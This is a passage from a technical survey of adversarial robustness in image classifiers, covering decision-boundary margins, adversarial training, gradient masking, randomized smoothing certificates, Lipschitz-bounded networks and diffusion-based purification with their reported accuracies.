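| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

These counts put limits on the mean distance. It is at most 0.19 for the ordinary network and at least 0.64 for the adversarially trained one, so it more than tripled. Forty images have a measured margin above 1, twice the size of the training perturbations. (The paper's abstract speaks of distances that "reduce" after adversarial training, but its data and discussion show that they grow.)

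All these distances are upper limits. The two networks are probably the same ones that Ilyas and colleagues attacked with PGD in 2019, since their accuracies on ordinary images match to two decimal places. At a distance of 0.5, the robust network kept 70.90% accuracy under PGD and 65.4% under the search by Paiton and colleagues. With only 100 images, the difference could be due to chance. But both methods use gradients, so their agreement does not rule out gradient masking.

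The distances along the other perpendicular directions indicate how much of the space around an image contains adversarial examples. In the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.25 of the image even along the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images. In the adversarially trained network, it was that close along the first direction for 12 images, along the second for two, and along the fourth for none. Paiton and colleagues also searched in 100 random directions within each of the subspaces spanned by these directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, which is evidence against the old idea that adversarial examples sit in small isolated pockets.

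The CIFAR-10 results come from one network per architecture and training method, so random differences between training runs could have affected the exact numbers. But a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, showed the same pattern, and the training method mattered far more than the architecture. On 500 MNIST images, accuracy at a distance of 2 was 1.77% with ordinary training and 68.99% with adversarial training.

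Ordinary training also tends to shrink the margin over time. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the average distance to the boundary with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps to that classifier's boundary. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training. It declined even while test accuracy was still improving, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. With adversarial training, the same architectures kept a relatively high average distance and the decline was much weaker, so the networks had enough capacity for larger margins.

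### Why a flatter loss goes with a larger margin

The collapsed networks from single-step training had a sharply curved loss near the data, which made FGSM ineffective against them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training on stronger attacks makes the loss less curved. They trained ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, for another 10 to 20 epochs on DeepFool examples.

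They measured curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along different directions, and an eigenvalue of zero means the loss is a straight line along that direction. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were very large. After the extra training, these eigenvalues dropped sharply, and plots through the input space showed a flatter boundary further from the image.

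A flatter loss also makes simple attacks nearly as good as complex ones. With perturbations of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The adversarially trained network kept 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a lower limit on the margin, assuming that a quadratic function describes the loss near the image. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the prediction, g the size of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue. Then the Euclidean margin is at least

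(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

With g = 1 and c = 1, a nearly flat loss gives a lower limit of 1 on the margin. Raising ν to 4 cuts this limit to 0.5, and raising it to 12 cuts it to a third, because curvature lets the loss climb faster than it would at its initial slope. There is a matching upper limit, which equals the lower one when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The measured alignment between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect alignment.

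The formula also gives a larger margin when the gradient is small, but the researchers warn that a tiny gradient can simply mean that the quadratic approximation fails farther from the input. This happened in defensive distillation.

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a defence that reduces curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss ℓ:

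‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient, and h is a small distance. The penalty is large when the gradient changes between the image and a nearby point. CURE never trains on the loss at an adversarial example, and it needs two gradient computations per step where a strong attack needs about ten. After 20 epochs of this extra training, the CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD at 8/255 were:

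| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

A penalty on gradients could easily mask them, so the researchers tested for masking. Raising PGD to 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates its direction from the network's outputs, without using gradients, left accuracy at 44.5%. It found a stronger perturbation than PGD for only a few images. These are good signs, although the researchers did not test the network against an attack designed to defeat CURE.

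Curvature is therefore probably a cause of the robustness, but not the only one. CURE falls short of adversarial training by 4 to 7 points, which the researchers attribute either to effects that a quadratic approximation leaves out or to imperfect settings. Making networks more linear near the data made them more robust, which goes against the early idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

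Paiton and colleagues later measured the curvature of the boundary itself, using a formula they derived to correct errors in earlier work. On 50 images, they also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, especially along the directions in which the boundary was closest. A boundary can be flat near each image and still have to wind between many images to keep its distance from all of them, so this finding need not conflict with the view of Mądry and colleagues that a robust boundary is more complicated and so needs a larger network.

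### Margins along the features that a network uses

An average distance to the boundary does not show which directions became safer. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin separately in different sets of directions. They started with artificial data in which one of 100 directions identified the class and the other 99 were noise. The trained network placed its boundary close to the data only along the direction that identified the class. The median margin was 2.5 in that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it.

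For real images, nobody knows the useful directions in advance. The researchers therefore split images into spatial frequencies, from low (broad patches of light and dark) to high (fine pixel-level texture). Networks for MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images, the pattern of margins largely swapped too, so the pattern came from the data, not the architecture.

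Networks for CIFAR-10 had small margins at all frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images, the resulting network became almost insensitive to changes at those frequencies and lost only about 3 points of accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the original images relied on fine texture and had only 27.45% accuracy on filtered images. This agrees with the account of non-robust features.

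Adversarial training increased the margin at all frequencies, most of all at high ones. This is odd because the perturbations used in training were concentrated at low frequencies. Results on a second artificial dataset suggest why. The dataset had a simple feature of adjustable size, which required only a straight boundary, and a larger feature, which required a boundary with many turns. When the simple feature was smaller than about 0.2, the network used the larger feature and hardly used the simple one. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the simple feature. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases. A small shift in the training data along one direction can therefore change the boundary drastically along another.

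Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think that the small perturbations in adversarial training make some features less useful, so the network stops using them and its boundary moves far away along those directions. In one experiment, they replaced only 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and continued training. The distance to the boundary along the old adversarial directions grew a lot for those 100 images and much less for others. They measured these distances with DeepFool, so they are also upper limits. The explanation accounts for the drop in ordinary accuracy, because some of the fine texture that a robust network doesn't use was informative.

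### Leaderboard results and MeanSparse

Most later attempts to improve robust accuracy build on this method. Researchers compare them on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack. The need for a common standard became clear in 2020, when AutoAttack's creators, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, ran it on more than 50 published defences. The accuracy they measured was lower than reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points, according to the review *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026).

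A leaderboard score is still only an upper limit on a model's robustness. Talluri describes imbalanced gradients, in which one part of an attack's loss dominates its gradient and pushes the attack in a poor direction. An attack built to avoid this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

*MeanSparse* (2024) shows why a high score can be hard to interpret. The method modifies a network that has already gone through adversarial training, and the paper presents it as a way to improve robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. It works on channels, the separate feature maps inside a network, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. For each channel, it records the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. Before every activation function, it then replaces a value a as follows:

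a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and stays as it is otherwise

One setting, α, controls the width of the blocked range for the whole network. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little useful information but give an attacker something to exploit. If so, blocking them resembles dropping the weak features in the linear example and could really move the boundary.

But the operation also has a derivative of zero inside the blocked range and a jump at each edge, like the staircase in thermometer encoding. Suppose the mean is 0 and the blocked range extends to 0.2. A change from 0.05 to 0.15 has no effect, but a change from 0.15 to 0.25 moves the output from 0 to 0.25, more than twice the change in the input. The operation therefore suppresses some perturbations and amplifies others, and an attacker who follows the plain gradient sees neither effect.

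A convincing test would use BPDA, which defeated thermometer encoding. Transferring adversarial examples from the unmodified network would also help, since that network's gradients have no blocked ranges. AutoAttack's gradient-free component provides some protection against this kind of masking, but it does not replace an adaptive attack.

### A margin in one norm

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues looked much more robust than their CIFAR-10 network. It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, even though the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues got a similar result from a network with no adversarial training, simply by rounding every input pixel to 0 or 1.

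Rounding works because most MNIST pixels are almost black or white. A change of 0.3 leaves a black pixel below 0.5, so rounding undoes it. The margin in the maximum norm is real, but it depends on this property of the dataset, which colour photographs don't share.

Rounding can even help an attacker who is limited in Euclidean distance. Pushing ten black pixels just past 0.5 takes a perturbation of length 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6. Rounding then turns those pixels fully white, a change of length √10, or about 3.2, which is about twice the perturbation the attacker made.

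Results on other datasets also show that robustness in one norm carries over only partly to others. MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that Talluri reviews, tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, accuracy was below that of random guessing, even for models that did well on average. Any classifier fails against a strong enough attack, so that result depends partly on the range of strengths tested. Talluri puts the gap between average and worst-case robustness at 23.5 points for leading CIFAR-10 models.

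### Masking within multi-step training

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm, which they had not used in training. Under PGD, the network kept fairly good accuracy even for perturbations of length 4.5, large enough that some of the altered digits could confuse a person. This seemed to show that robustness had carried over from the training norm to the Euclidean norm.

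*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) casts doubt on such results. The paper compares MNIST networks trained separately against PGD in the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm and the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). Under gradient attacks in the Euclidean and ℓ₁ norms, the network trained in the maximum norm had a lower loss than the networks trained against those attacks. The paper attributes this to gradient masking. A network that had learnt something like rounding would behave this way, because the gradient of rounding is zero everywhere except at the threshold and so gives an attack no direction in which to change the input.

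This affects training as well as testing. If a masked network has a lower loss under PGD than a robust one, training against PGD can favour the masked network, just as single-step training can favour a loss surface that defeats FGSM. This didn't happen here, and the networks trained in the Euclidean and ℓ₁ norms seemed genuinely robust in their own norms. The paper still concludes that training against a strong gradient attack can lower the loss by masking, and suggests gradient-free attacks or certified defences as alternatives, though both take more computation.

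Gradient masking was more common when networks were trained against several norms at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined two simple ways to combine PGD attacks in three norms on MNIST, either using the most damaging attack for each image or averaging over all three. The resulting networks resisted gradient attacks reasonably well, but many training runs ended with masked gradients. To detect this, the paper added a gradient-free attack to its tests and counted each network's worst result. The outcome also depended heavily on the training settings.

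Masking can also occur in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training. Its loss has two terms, one for errors on ordinary images and one for how much the network's output changes under attack. A weight β sets the balance between them, so a user can trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. According to Talluri, research presented at ICLR in 2025 found that TRADES can mask gradients at certain combinations of β, batch size and learning rate, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The researchers detected the masking by checking whether the attack had reached a point where no small step would raise the loss further, and they reduced it by adding random noise to the training images.

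## Randomized smoothing: a margin that can be proved

The margins measured in adversarially trained networks are all upper limits. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a certified lower limit on its margin. Earlier researchers had proved such guarantees, but with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the largest radius that the method can guarantee without further knowledge of the classifier.

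### A vote over noisy copies

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, has f label the noisy copy, and returns the label that f gives most often over all possible draws of the noise. Let p_A be the probability that f returns this most common label, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

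R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If the split were 90% to 10%, R would be 0.64. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

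For a linear classifier, R equals the margin. The example with one strong and 100 weak features had a score of 3 and a Euclidean margin of 3/√5, or 1.34. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5 = 1.12, so the score stays positive with probability Φ(3/1.12) = Φ(2.68). The formula gives R = 0.5 × 2.68 = 1.34. The steep tanh would not change this, because the calculation uses only the labels that f returns.

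### Why the radius holds

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues prove it by considering the worst case for the base classifier f. A perturbation δ of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f returns label A on a share p_A of the original cloud, so f may give the wrong label on the remaining 1 − p_A, wherever errors reduce R the most.

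The most damaging place is where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. This ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not vary at right angles to it. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input. For this f, the probability of label A after the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the cat example, a perturbation of length 1 leaves "cat" with at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or 63%, of the votes.

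The argument depends on how far the cloud moves compared with its spread in the direction it moves. This is why noise can protect against a perturbation much shorter than the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, but its spread along any single direction is 0.5.

The proof also shows that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B for which the smoothed answer changes. A particular network may still be robust beyond R. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radius, they succeeded on only some of the images.

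### A guarantee for the vote, not for the network

The certificate applies only to the vote g, not to the network f. In the cat example, f mislabels one noisy copy in a hundred, and it may also mislabel the original image. An attacker might fool f with a tiny change, so the certificate doesn't protect anyone who uses the network alone. Random resizing hid the network's boundary from attackers who didn't average over the random draws. Smoothing uses the average itself as the classifier, and its guarantee within R also covers attackers who average.

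Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and, from the share with that label, compute a lower confidence limit for p_A at the 99.9% level.
3. If the limit is above one half, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with the limit in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

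The chance of reporting too large a radius is thus at most 0.1% per image. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", using the limit in place of 0.99 shortens the radius of 1.16 by less than 0.02. The sample size matters more for very stable images. Even if every copy gets the same label, 10,000 copies are only enough to prove that p_A is above 0.9993, so the reported radius cannot exceed 3.2σ.

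Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 test images, and trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote instead. An ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause abstentions by finding a perturbation inside R that makes the vote nearly even. The smoothed answer doesn't change, but the sampled vote can no longer establish it.

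Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because noise destroys information. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, but accuracy on ImageNet still dropped from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. A larger σ gives longer certified radii, but for fewer images. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the best σ varies a lot from image to image, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose it. The proof still works if the chosen σ is constant throughout the certified region. The second classifier's certificate guarantees this within its own radius, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii.

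### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Smoothing has to sample because it treats the network as a black box. The alternative is to build a network whose sensitivity is known in advance. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate. If F_y is the highest score and F_j the second highest, the prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

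( F_y − F_j ) / ( √2 · L )

A lead of 0.5 in a network with L = 1 therefore guarantees a radius of 0.35. The lead can only be interpreted relative to L. Defensive distillation made the logits about a hundred times larger, but this multiplied both the lead and L, so their ratio stayed the same. The same reasoning applies to smoothing, because the transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

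Every ordinary network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. This bound is usually far too high, because the layers rarely all amplify the same perturbation by the maximum amount. The common solution is to give every layer a constant of at most 1. Orthogonal matrices work particularly well because they preserve lengths, which keeps the bound close to the true constant. Training then has to enlarge the lead of the correct class, since a network with L = 1 and tiny leads has valid but useless certificates.

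Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Each training step moves the weight matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices, so the matrices need no separate correction afterwards. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one position instead of using convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that, with wrap-around edges, a shift (with or without a change of sign) is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances. Certification takes one pass through the network and involves no probability of failure. The attention layers used in language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

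### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated value. The smoothing methods with the best recent results pass each noisy image through a denoiser, a network that removes noise, before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately and returns images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They therefore searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

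The radii in the table are Euclidean distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Where a row gives two values for ordinary accuracy, they come from two models, one for each radius.

| Method | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 67%, 57% | – | 49% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser and fixed σ, measured by Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | 74.4% | – | 64.4% | 52.4% |
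| Smoothing with a chosen σ, Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | 74.0% | – | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 79% | – | 74% | 64% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57.0%, 41.0% | 41.2% | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | – | 62.8% | 46.6% |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | – | – |

On ImageNet, smoothing does much better than the deterministic method at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues evaluated only 100 images, so their 74% and 64% have standard errors of four to five points, but these are small compared with the lead of about 40 points. Choosing σ for each image did not help at these radii, but it lets one model also certify 17.0% of images at radius 2.0. The model with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies none at that radius, because 10,000 samples limit its certified radius to 1.6.

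There has been less progress on CIFAR-10. The 62.8% at radius 0.5 is slightly below the 63.4% that Hedayatnia and colleagues list for a smoothing method from 2019. LipNeXt has a higher certified accuracy of 81.7%, but at a radius of only 36/255, or 0.14. At 108/255, or 0.42, its certified accuracy is 55.8%.

All these figures are well below the scores that networks reach under attack. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.86% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 22 points above the smoothed classifier. For the maximum norm at 8/255, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists certified accuracies of at most 35.3%, while multi-step adversarial training with averaged weights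 kept about 50% under AutoAttack in Pan's comparison.

Part of this gap may come from proofs that are too cautious and part from networks that really are less robust. In the maximum norm, less robust networks account for most of it. One network listed by Lai and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy of 35.7% under attack, so the proof underestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Training had made the network easy to verify, but its accuracy was only 52.0% even without an attack. For smoothing, the gap comes partly from the proof. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes some of the difference between certificates and PGD results to the fact that the standard proof ignores the base network's Lipschitz constant. Including an estimate of this constant narrowed the difference but made the certificate only approximate.

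The Euclidean certificates also guarantee little against attackers who change every pixel slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. A certificate of 0.5 covers uniform changes of only about 2.3 brightness steps in such an image, and a third of a step in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Lai and colleagues' network had a certified accuracy of 57.2% at a Euclidean radius of 72/255, but an accuracy of only 21.0% under maximum-norm attacks of 8/255.

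### CLEVER and the difference between a bound and an estimate

Before smoothing worked on large networks, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the margin with less computation. Their score, CLEVER, samples the size of the gradient at random points around an input to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, which is the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the top class's lead by this constant gives a distance that would be a lower limit on the margin if the constant were exact rather than estimated.

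*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that masking defeats the CLEVER score just as it defeats gradient attacks. If each input value is first rounded up to one of 255 levels, a fragile network behaves almost as before. But the rounding function is a staircase, like the one in thermometer encoding, and random points almost never land on a jump. CLEVER therefore finds only zero gradients, as it would for a constant function, and gives the network an extremely high robustness score.

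Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant. This answers the possible objection that CLEVER applies only to functions with such a constant. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, its slope is 5. The network's true Lipschitz constant may then be up to five times as large as before, so a valid certificate would have to shrink, while CLEVER's robustness estimate can grow without limit.

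Smoothing also draws random samples, but it uses them to estimate a probability, which is much safer. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and its confidence limit holds for any network. The largest gradient, which CLEVER estimates, can occur in a region so small that no sample lands there, and the error then goes undetected. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER can still give reasonable values if the user knows about the staircase and removes it, but the score doesn't show whether one is present. Saturated units that round a tiny gradient to zero can accidentally have the same effect as a staircase.

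### Certificates and rounding errors

A smoothing certificate can be false even when the proof behind it is correct, because the proof assumes real numbers and computers round. The proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping smoothly. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to an input and rounding the sum can leave traces of the original value in the last digits, which a specially built classifier can detect. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, constructed a classifier for which standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8, and they extended the construction to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

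Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked deterministic certificates, including the exact formula for linear classifiers. They searched near the edge of the certified region for perturbations that rounding errors push across the boundary, and found them for linear classifiers and neural networks.

Both problems can be fixed. Jin and colleagues computed with intervals that always contain the true value, so rounding can only make the certified radius smaller. Voráček and Hein changed the sampling procedure, and for the standard classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates matched the old ones and took about as long to compute, so the published certified accuracies are probably not far off. The false radius of 1.26 came from a classifier designed to produce it, so the danger is greatest when someone must trust a certificate for a model that another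 party supplied.

### When a larger margin is worse

A certificate proves that a model's answer is stable around an input, but that answer can be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate then only guarantees that the model stays wrong nearby. A model that is right about an input can also give the same answer too far away from it. Suppose pictures of a 3 and an 8 are a distance of 2 apart. If a classifier labels the 3 correctly with a certified radius of 2.5, it provably calls the 8 a 3 as well. If it labels both correctly, the boundary must pass between them, so their two margins can add up to at most 2.

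Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens in practice. They altered handwritten digits, staying within a model's certified radius, until human labellers saw a different digit. The model's answer provably stayed the same, so it was wrong. They called these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples and found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models more vulnerable to them.

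Robust accuracy cannot detect this because it treats the original label as correct everywhere within ε, which is false if ε is too large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a maximum-norm perturbation of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust at that radius. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to overly robust features, patterns that predict the label throughout the dataset but remain unchanged when the true label changes. These are the counterpart of non-robust features, and a test set doesn't expose them if it contains few images near the true boundary between classes.

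Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found a related drawback of adversarial training. It pushed the boundary further away than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which reduced ordinary accuracy. For each image x with adversarial perturbation r, they added the training example x + 2r, labelled with the class that an ordinarily trained network gives to x + r. The network learns to keep its answer at x + r but change it by x + 2r, which limits the margin in that direction. Accuracy improved notably without a loss of robustness, so at least some of the extra distance was unnecessary. This fits the large margins that Paiton and colleagues measured for many images.

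The boundary should therefore lie beyond the attacker's budget but before the nearest input with a different true label, and the distance to such inputs varies between images and directions. The mean margin grows whenever the boundary moves further away, even past these inputs, and it is infinite for a classifier that always answers "cat". A larger mean margin is good evidence for a defence only if the classifier also changes its answer where a person would. For photographs, the certified radii reached so far are much too small for this upper limit to matter, because a Euclidean perturbation of 1.0 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step. The limit matters more for MNIST, where a maximum-norm budget of 0.4 can reduce the contrast between a white stroke and its black background to a fifth of its original value.

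## Diffusion purification: cleaning the input before classifying it

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a generative model, and usually classifies a single cleaned copy, whereas randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5.4 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison. Later evaluations at the same radius gave much lower figures, including one of 17%.

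### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is an image generator built around a network that has learnt to remove noise. It can turn pure noise into a new image through many small denoising steps. DiffPure uses only the last part of this process:

1. Add noise to the input x. With Gaussian noise ε, the noisy image is √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The number α shrinks as the diffusion time t* rises from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1.
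2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step of length h replaces the image x by x + ½βh · (x + 2s(x, t)) + √(βh) · z. Here s is the network's estimate of the direction in which noisy images become more probable, β is the noise rate at time t, and z is fresh random noise. With h = 0.001, this takes 100 steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the defence is not specific to one norm. With a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, 70.9% against perturbations within a Euclidean radius of 1, and 55.0% against slight spatial distortions. A network adversarially trained in the maximum norm kept 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

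### Why the margin might grow

Nie and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial perturbation is a fine local pattern, so noise should mask it while leaving the object recognisable. The diffusion model should then restore a natural image. They proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases. But too much noise erases the object, so accuracy under attack first rises with t* and then falls.

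The proof doesn't establish how close the two distributions are at t* = 0.1, and a calculation suggests that the noise alone is not enough to bring them close together. With the standard noise schedule, the first step is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels to each pixel value. The attacker can change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels. Changing them all by 8 moves the image by √3072 × 8/43, or about 10 standard deviations of the noise along the direction of the perturbation. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images therefore hardly overlap.

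A vote over many purified copies could be certified, since it is a form of randomized smoothing. If 99% of the copies got the right label, the certified Euclidean radius would be about 0.40, while a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has length 1.74. Any protection beyond the certified radius depends on how the denoising network treats the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the clean image and more often weaken or redirect the perturbation.

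DiffPure itself does not combine repeated runs by voting, so it has no fixed decision boundary. The same image can get different labels on different runs, and a perturbation may succeed in only some of them.

### Why its gradients are hard to compute

An attacker has to differentiate through all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Standard software stores the intermediate values of every step, so Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory. The attacker also has to average the gradient over random draws, which multiplies the computation. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies vanishing and exploding gradients as further obstacles.

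Many earlier evaluations of purifiers avoided the problem by using BPDA, treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This worked against PixelDefend, but DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under the same attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to how much diffusion changes the image. Blurring and JPEG compression return nearly the same image, but a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even a clean one, so the gradient at the purified image is a poor guide to how to change the original.

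Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It solves a second equation that runs from the cleaned image back to the noisy one and reconstructs the intermediate images as it goes, so it needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They used these gradients to run AutoAttack on 512 test images and averaged over 20 draws.

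### The successive evaluations

Lee and Kim found a better approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and this shortened process fits in memory. They computed gradients through it and tested the resulting images on the defence. With 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per gradient, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the same attack with adjoint gradients.

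The choice of attack also mattered. Accuracy was still 63.60% under AutoAttack, even with gradients from the shortened process, so Lee and Kim recommended evaluating purifiers using PGD with averaging.

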